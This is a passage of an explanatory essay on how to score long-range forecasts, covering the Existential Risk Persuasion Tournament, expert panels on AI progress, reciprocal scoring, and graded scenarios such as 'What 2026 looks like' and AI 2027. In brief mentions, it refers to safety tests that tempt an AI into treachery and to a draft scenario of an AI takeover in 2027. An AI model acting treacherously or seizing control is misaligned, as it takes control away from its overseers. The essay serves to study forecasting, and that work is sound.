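The projection is weak evidence, though, because the curve is based on forecasts of at most 25 years. Saying 50% every time is also a poor strategy when events are rare. Someone who had said 0% for every country would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

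### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Scoring forecasts that people made decades ago would be a quicker way to learn about long-range forecasting. Muehlhauser tried this for forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for existing studies, considered grading old forecasts himself, and then commissioned a new study from researchers who had done similar work. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these efforts.

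Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Other forecasts are clear but lack the statistics needed to check them. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The two sources that the commissioned study found gave no figures for 2000, and the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn.

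We may learn little even from a forecast that passes both tests. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. The forecaster gave no probability or range, so we can't tell whether the miss should count against them. We would also need to know what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted. Muehlhauser found that long-range exercises rarely allow such a comparison. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts, which would not have encouraged forecasters to try hard.

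The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He regards Tetlock's research as the closest thing to a sound test, but he doubts how far its results apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, which staff write quickly and which often concern things with no clear base rate.

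### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect long-range forecasts that could be scored later. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or related risks. They answered 172 questions, some due within two years and others in 2100, and tried to change one another's minds in writing, with bonuses for persuasive arguments.

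Few participants in the tournament changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert ended with an estimate of a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually drawn to the subject. Another reader quoted the report's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

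#### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

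But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Tetlock and colleagues had found that averaging helped most at the 25-year horizon. Someone who needs a long-range forecast therefore has good reason to prefer the average of several people's forecasts to the forecast of the person with the most impressive past success.

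The participants were badly wrong about AI. Four questions were about its performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
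| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad gold is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The four results clearly weren't independent, because all of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly. If we treat them as one surprise, the Bayes factor is about 2.5, or 1.3 bits, in the experts' favor. If they had been independent, the factors would multiply to 65, or six bits.

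The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. Expecting little change is generally sensible, since most things change slowly, and it probably helped many of them become superforecasters. But it makes their record depend on how many questions concern something that is about to speed up.

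#### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. It sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

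These data therefore don't support anyone who argues that the better forecasters take their side about extinction. But short-range skill may still help at long range. Suppose that people who are accurate at short range make smaller errors about 2100 than others, and that both groups are as likely to guess too high as too low. Both groups will then have the same median, and the correlation between accuracy and worry will be zero, even though the accurate people are better at long-range forecasting. We can't yet tell whether they are, because we would have to compare their forecasts with what happens.

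The record also covers only 38 questions. If each question is as informative about skill as in the Good Judgment Project, their scores have a combined reliability of about 0.41. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would then appear as about 0.13, and with 169 people, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction. The data rule out a strong link, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

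Even in 2100, the outcome would do little to show which group forecast better. Survival would favor the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 6% by a Bayes factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.94, or 0.07 bits. Extinction would favor the experts by 2.6 bits, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, but the institute had not tested them.

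### AI forecasts scored in 2026

By late 2026 there were many more AI forecasts to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

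Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

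The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly events can catch up with a forecast. In a LEAP survey open from 20 April to 11 May, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.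 On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

#### Is this a fair test?

Nearly all the misses have one cause, so they count less against people with excellent general records than they seem to. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend, and that he often forecast something halfway between. The faster progress continued. Someone who guessed wrong about that would miss on mathematics, coding and revenue together, so dozens of wrong forecasts amount to only a few independent mistakes. People who always expect AI to move fast would have scored well, as optimists do in a rising stock market.

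A fairer test includes questions that someone who expected everything to speed up would get wrong. Revenue may be one, since Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI's effect on economic output and employment is another, and he and most other forecasters were right that it would not yet be large.

Not every group of forecasters failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict AI scores on several tests one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was fairly close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. These respondents had expected more from AI by the end of 2025 than most LEAP members later expected by the end of 2026.

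Superforecasters have also changed their minds faster than experts. LEAP asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. An early mistake about AI therefore doesn't reliably show who is more cautious now, let alone who will be right.

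Both groups still think general human-level AI is a long way off. LEAP defines it as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Each group gives a 20% chance that it won't arrive by 2100, so the year by which they think it will more likely than not have arrived is several years later. Both groups underestimated AI progress over 18 months, which is some reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves on tests without misjudging how long it takes to replace every kind of office worker.

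### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose *reciprocal scoring* as a way to judge long-range forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organizer randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each team predicts the other's median forecast, for example of the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and is scored on how close it comes. The teams get their scores within days.

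The method is meant to make honest effort the best strategy. A team that can't talk to its opponents, but knows that they are skilled and trying hard, shares only the evidence about pandemics with them. The team's best guess about its opponents' answer is therefore its best guess about the truth. This fails if the teams collude, or if everyone expects everyone else to save effort by writing 50%, so the organizer needs rules that make these shortcuts impractical.

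The method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. Suppose the institute had scored superforecasters this way on the Olympiad question in 2022. Someone who said 2.3% would have received a perfect score for matching the group exactly, but a Brier score of 0.95 in 2025. Someone who said 30% would have scored worse in 2022 but much better in 2025, with a Brier score of 0.49. Karger and colleagues call such scores a silver standard, to be trusted only when they also help predict real outcomes.

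The tournament gives some reason for caution about using skill at predicting other people's views as a substitute for accuracy. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, while those who were best at predicting real events did not tend toward higher or lower estimates. Questions about other people's views are also easy to misread, because expecting a quarter of a panel to choose an answer is different from giving that answer a 25% chance. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after a reader found an error in how it had presented such a question.

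Another approach is to find early signs of the long-range outcome and score people on those. Karger and colleagues want each sign to be closely related to the outcome but not to the other signs, so that each adds new information. It is hard to find signs on which people with opposing views of the outcome disagree. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators. If both sides give an event the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1 whether or not the event happens.

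A listener can also check whether a forecaster's estimates for different periods are consistent with each other. If the risk of an event is 1% a year, and each year is independent, the risk over 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Some people add up the years and say 100%, and others stay near 1%. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave an event 10% or more over five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, though one small study can't show that following the formula always goes with accuracy. The formula assumes a constant risk, but a forecaster might have good reason to expect the risk to rise or fall.

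Karger and colleagues suspect that we may need long-range visionaries less than we think. They think the most useful people in forecasting tournaments will probably be those who keep revising short-range forecasts, early enough for governments to adjust. The Good Judgment Project's evidence is directly relevant to that work, provided that the danger gives a few years' warning.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

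The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by a Bayes factor of 9, or 3.2 bits. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by about an eighth of a bit. Other questions cover global temperature, the cost of hydrogen, the share of people in work and the use of nuclear weapons.

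Comparing the same people across horizons will give the more valuable result. If those who were most accurate by 2025 are also the most accurate in 2030, that would be evidence that accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight. The institute also wants to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from everyone else. It plans to repeat the comparison with the questions that resolve in 2050.

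## How should a long scenario be graded, and what does a good grade show?

A *scenario*, a forecast written as a connected story, usually lacks the deadlines and rules for settling the answer that the tournament's 2030 questions have. To score one, a grader must first pull out the separate claims, decide what each meant, and judge how hard each was to foresee.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* is a good case to try this on, because nearly all the time it covers has passed and its success is one reason people take *AI 2027* seriously. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 as a continuation, and went on like this until 2026. He gave no probabilities. He wrote that he had made up many details to keep the story concrete and fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

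### Hits, misses and luck

Kokotajlo expected companies to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay to talk to. He expected the biggest models of 2023 to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and to earn that back within about a year. He also expected models to write notes to themselves while working on an answer, which researchers now call chain of thought. In his story, developers by 2025 cared less about size and more about running models for longer in "bureaucracies", his word for systems in which several AIs divide up a job and check one another's work. In 2026 AI assistants finally became useful.

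Most of this happened. Collier notes that training costs passed $100 million in 2023 and that OpenAI ended the year with annualized revenue above $2 billion. Kokotajlo also expected safety researchers in 2025 to build artificial situations that tempt an AI into treachery, and then to argue about the confusing results. Collier thinks that happened a lot.

His biggest mistake was about propaganda. In the story, AI makes persuasion and censorship so effective that by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. American conservatives have their own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo told Collier he basically got this wrong. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in the left's favor, and he had assumed they would continue with better tools. Some stopped,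 and others switched sides.

He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation board game Diplomacy in 2025, and thought that training on such games would produce useful agents. A Diplomacy AI arrived in 2022, and useful agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024. That post says "He got it all right" before listing exceptions.

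He made several errors by underestimating the pace of change. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he estimates that the number is already in the billions.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he made his predictions by starting from existing technology and repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can learn to write it, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself, and several chatbots can work together. He thinks he got lucky with the exact years.

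If he is right about that, the essay is good evidence that he could foresee the order of events, but weaker evidence that he can date them. This matters for *AI 2027* because many of its doubters agree that AI will eventually do most of what it describes, but disagree about when.

### Thirty-five claims in an hour

In February 2025 a reader of the essay graded its chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. The grader listed everything that could reasonably count as a prediction and gave each one 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong.

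| Chapter | Claims | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 35 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

The grader's total row lists 8 ambiguous claims and 6 wrong ones, which leaves two of the 35 claims unaccounted for. The grader also reports an average score of 1.43 out of 2, but the rows in the table average 1.34. Some scores changed after the grader discussed them with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the figures may come from different drafts.

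These slips don't change the overall result much, but they are consistent with quick grading. The grader spent roughly an hour on all 35 claims, less than two minutes on each, and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

The grader also scored each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the claim was already common knowledge, a 2 that experts agreed on it, and a 3 that it was speculative but in line with the trend. A 4 meant it was above the trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 that it was prescient with no trend to go on. The grader multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, and the essay averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

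Taking difficulty into account is better than counting hits because it gives little credit for obvious claims. Someone who made only true statements that everybody already knew would average 2. But the formula oddly gives a near miss on a wild claim a 5 and a completely correct claim that experts agreed on a 4. The grader also set the difficulty in 2025, after learning what had happened, when it is hard to remember how strange a claim sounded in 2021.

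Another grader could have graded the same predictions differently. One of the three predictions that most impressed this grader was that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of 2023. But Collier described this prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss, since developers did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. The grader also listed the claim that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 among the worst predictions, but a reader replied that it had seemed completely right.

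### What counts as one claim?

The 35 claims provide less evidence than 35 independent claims would, because most of those about chatbots, revenue, training costs and assistants depend on whether language models would keep improving as developers spent more on them. If the successes have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the 35 claims are equivalent to about three independent ones, by the formula used above for American states. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about eight.

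Nobody has measured the real correlation. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on how society would respond, as we would expect if a few underlying beliefs decided most of the verdicts. His correct belief about how capable the models would become led to many correct predictions. His beliefs about propaganda and about chip factories each led to several wrong claims.

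A forecaster can inflate a record, even unintentionally, by counting closely related predictions separately. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an outside grading of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, gives an extreme example in which someone forecasts computer performance for each of 1,000 consecutive minutes. The forecaster would almost certainly get all of them right or all of them wrong.

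Vague claims are also easy to get right. One of the 35 is that in 2022 "the hype is building", which a grader would probably have marked correct in any year since. Another is that the most computation used in any one training run by 2024 would be about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Getting that right to within a factor of two would be a real achievement, yet the two claims count equally in the total.

The grade also depends on which predictions the grader extracts. The same person asked an AI model to pull predictions out of the 2021 essay. It merged some claims that the human had kept separate, skipped several passages, and found two predictions that the human had missed, one of which was about 2022 but appeared in the chapter on 2024. Because Kokotajlo wrote the essay as a story, there is no correct list to check either set of predictions against.

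Spicer tried a similar approach in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, using predictions Isaac Asimov made in a newspaper article. Human graders had found 14 predictions and the AI found 15. Ten predictions appeared in both sets, and the AI gave seven of them the same score as the humans had. Spicer expects that with more examples in its instructions the AI would agree with human graders about 90% of the time. That would make grading much cheaper, but an AI tuned to agree with one set of graders can't independently check whether they were right.

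### Kurzweil's grades, from 94% to 30%

Kurzweil's record shows how much can depend on who does the grading. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what the world would be like in 2009. He later graded the predictions himself, most fully in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions in the book and marked 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. In another tally, he counted 127 correct out of 147, or 86%.

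*Assessing Kurzweil* reports how volunteers graded the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. The list had 172 predictions because whoever drew it up split the text more finely than Kurzweil did. Nine volunteers marked 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Each group was undecided on slightly more than a tenth of the predictions.

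So the same book's success rate ranges from 30% to 94%. Kurzweil probably read his own sentences generously, and may have believed that some technologies were more common in 2009 than they were. But the volunteers may have graded too harshly if they hadn't heard of the newest products or misunderstood him.

Dividing a passage into more or fewer predictions can also raise or lower its grade. In one volunteer's example, Kurzweil wrote in two linked sentences that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a passage whose only interesting claim had failed. But four sentences that all rest on one mistaken assumption count as four failures if someone grades them separately, and as one if Kurzweil treats them as a single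 prediction.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, graders found 52% of them flatly false, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Even if he was simply early, as some readers think, a forecaster who is ten years early has given bad advice to anyone who acted on the date.

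### Compared with whom?

Even a careful grade doesn't show skill until we know what others would have scored. Kokotajlo made this point in the essay when he invited anyone who held its mistakes against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to spend two days writing plausible histories of the future, criticizing the implausible parts of one another's drafts, and revising them. By October of that year, AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) had come out of two small workshops of this kind and published some of the resulting stories. These stories are the fairest comparison group for the essay, since their writers had the same information and the same task, and some sat in the same room. Someone could extract claims from all the stories and have them graded by people who don't know the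 authors. Kokotajlo's score would be unremarkable if the typical story scored 1.3 out of 2 and impressive if it scored 0.6, though the best of many stories will look good partly by luck, as with the market forecasters above.

#### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, went further back to answer a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if we don't just pick the ones who became famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Their fame comes from their stories and doesn't depend on whether their predictions came true.

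Arb left out the fiction. Its researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted the predictions about technology, which contractors helped to score. The work took about eight weeks. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions at least 30 years ahead.

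The table sets them beside two records of AI forecasts, with half a point for each ambiguous or partly correct claim.

| Forecaster | How far ahead | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, chapters on 2022–24 | up to about 3 years | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |
| State of AI Report, 2021–23 editions | 1 year | 14 | 3 | 10 | 57% |
| Clarke | 30 years or more | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% |
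| Asimov | 30 years or more | 23 | 14 | 29 | 45% |
| Heinlein | 30 years or more | 19 | 7 | 41 | 34% |

The three writers forecast ten times as far ahead as Kokotajlo did, so his higher score is no surprise. It is more useful to compare the writers with one another on the predictions that Arb gave a difficulty of 4 or 5. Clarke got 14 of these right and 10 wrong, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Heinlein's overall score comes largely from safe predictions, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

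In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and photographs. But in the same set of predictions, he wrote that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky concludes that the record is "fine", meaning that thoughtful people who make nonobvious predictions often get 40% to 50% of them right. He thinks this is enough to take today's more careful forecasts about AI seriously. He also cites a study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* accurate. His conclusion is reasonable, but a hit rate alone doesn't show how much to believe a particular claim. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts.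 If they had put 90% on every claim, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. If they meant that each claim had a 45% chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated. Without stated probabilities, readers can choose either interpretation.

#### A yearly list of AI predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. By the summer of 2026 it had graded 59 predictions, with 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The 2026 edition graded the ten made a year earlier and found only two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The total is now 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

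The table uses only the 27 predictions from the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions, because they cover roughly the same period as Kokotajlo's claims. The report's predictions were fully right 52% of the time, and his were fully right 54% of the time. If partly right predictions get half credit, he leads by ten points. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two lists of this length, even if every claim were independent.

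Kokotajlo made all his claims in August 2021, while the State of AI Report could make new predictions each year using the latest news, which counts in his favor. But many of the report's predictions were about specific and unlikely events, such as a particular takeover falling through, whereas some of his were as loose as "the hype is building". The report also grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for each verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

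They are weakest in areas where Kokotajlo was also weak. In a breakdown of the first 59 forecasts, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do, 44% on hardware and 38% on geopolitics. Many of the missed predictions came true later than forecast. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

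#### A survey with numbers in it

The survey of 2025 AI progress that Epoch AI reviewed was easier to grade than a scenario because its 421 respondents gave numbers, which nobody had to interpret. The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who expected human-level machines fairly soon. Their forecasts were close on most of the AI tests, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

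Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its models in certain areas. The median was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, almost the same as for answering 50% every time. A story that gives no probabilities can't be scored this way. Its author looks brilliant for writing that OpenAI raised all three levels, and nearly right for writing that it raised two, however likely the author thought either outcome was.

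Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the one-year questions as those who expected them later. Accuracy about 2025 therefore didn't show which camp was right about the 2030s, and there is no obvious reason why a good grade on a scenario would show more.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its speed

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year. For each numerical claim, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, rather than counting correct predictions. A result of 1 means on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

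Across all these measures, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what the story predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The team judged most claims without numbers to be on pace, including the claim that the first AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

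The 65% depends on how the team combined the measures. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The team thought this gave computing power too much weight, so, to its credit, it averaged within each category first, even though this lowered its grade.

Some of the qualitative claims were easier to get right than they look. The authors acknowledge that the description of how developers train models to follow a written specification was already true when the story was published. The story also says companies update their models "frequently", a word that one reader pointed out nobody had defined. It has one company leading the rest by three to nine months, but the authors now put the lead at two months at most, and the same reader asked which company they thought was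 ahead.

Grading a scenario by speed also produces a new forecast. The story sets the takeoff, the rapid climb from AI that can do all coding to superintelligence, in 2027. It came out 21 months before the start of that year. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months of progress would take 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The forecasters expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they get a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

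This method assumes that events will follow the story and that only the speed is in doubt. A speed of 65% can't show whether the story goes wrong later, for example because automating code speeds up research much less than the authors think. In 2025 a world heading for an intelligence explosion and one heading for steady progress would probably have looked much alike. The authors doubt they'll be very sure by the end of 2026 whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

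The forecasters have named some signs to watch, and checking those is more informative than regrading old claims. In the story, the leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so at least one of them had already reached $50 billion. Coding is a harder test. In a model of the story's timeline, AI can complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. METR's published result in May was 3.1 hours. Reaching three weeks by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months.

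### Two graders of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". It predicted AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, enormous spending on computing, and a race between the United States and China. At least two people have graded it, and they disagreed about its biggest mistake.

Revenue was the clearest miss in a March 2026 evaluation, for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis. Aschenbrenner had written of AI revenue reaching an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous figure at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion.

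*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) gave verdicts on eight predictions. It marked three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as wrong. For the wrong one, Aschenbrenner had expected openly available models to fall behind because the leading American labs would keep their methods secret. Instead, Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leaders. The scorecard left revenue out of the eight verdicts but noted that it was behind schedule.

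Readers disputed the verdict on open models. One argued that these models were a long way behind and that investors clearly believed in the leading labs' advantage. The grader replied that the essay's prediction is true if it means only that the very best models would remain private, but that its policy advice depends on the broader claim. The grader had at least said in advance what would change the verdict: a gap of more than 18 months lasting for two generations of models. Few graders do this, and it lets other people check the grade.

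The revenue verdict came too early. A reader remarked that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, given that it wasn't yet April. According to Epoch AI, revenue at the leading labs grew 4.8-fold in 2025. At that rate, revenue goes from $60 billion to $100 billion in four months, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

The prediction marked as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss came true roughly on time if he meant the whole industry. If he meant a single company, it was still a miss in July, because it had taken two companies to reach it. The grades of the essay's other claims may also change before their deadlines, for better or worse.

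### Why a detailed story is almost certainly false

Every detail an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true. "There will be a chip shortage in 2026" is at least as probable as "there will be a chip shortage in 2026, and talking heads will call it the Fourth Industrial Revolution", because every future that fits the longer sentence also fits the shorter one. If an author makes 35 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

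Claims with a shared cause succeed or fail together, so the whole scenario is more likely to come true than it would be if the claims were independent. The same correlation is why the 35 claims count as only about three pieces of evidence. But Kokotajlo built each year on the last, so the risks still multiply. If each of five chapters has a 70% chance of being broadly right given the ones before, the whole story has a 17% chance.

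Kokotajlo agrees. He told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that its author is certain to get many things wrong. A scenario should therefore be graded on whether it came closer to what happened than other equally detailed stories, not on whether it came true. Kokotajlo asked for this comparison in 2021.

Kokotajlo's reasons for writing stories hold even if the stories turn out to be false. Working through a possibility step by step can show that it is more plausible than it seemed, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix. People who argue about abstractions such as a "fast takeoff" can compare stories to find out whether they disagree. Writing also raises new questions. He began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings only when he reached that part of the essay. He sees writing stories as a complement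 to ordinary forecasting, not a substitute.

AI Impacts gives similar reasons for collecting scenarios. It wants to check that abstract views about AI, both frightening and reassuring, each have at least one believable concrete version. A collection of many stories can do this even if they all turn out false. A reader who has seen only the most famous story may think it is the most likely future, when it is just one that someone wrote out in detail.

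The 2021 essay leaves out some of Kokotajlo's most important claims. In a later note, he explained that he had stopped at 2026 partly because writing about an AI takeover was difficult and confusing. His unfinished draft had the takeover happening in 2027. He thought many readers who expected transformative AI to be decades away had found the published chapters about right, without noticing where they led.

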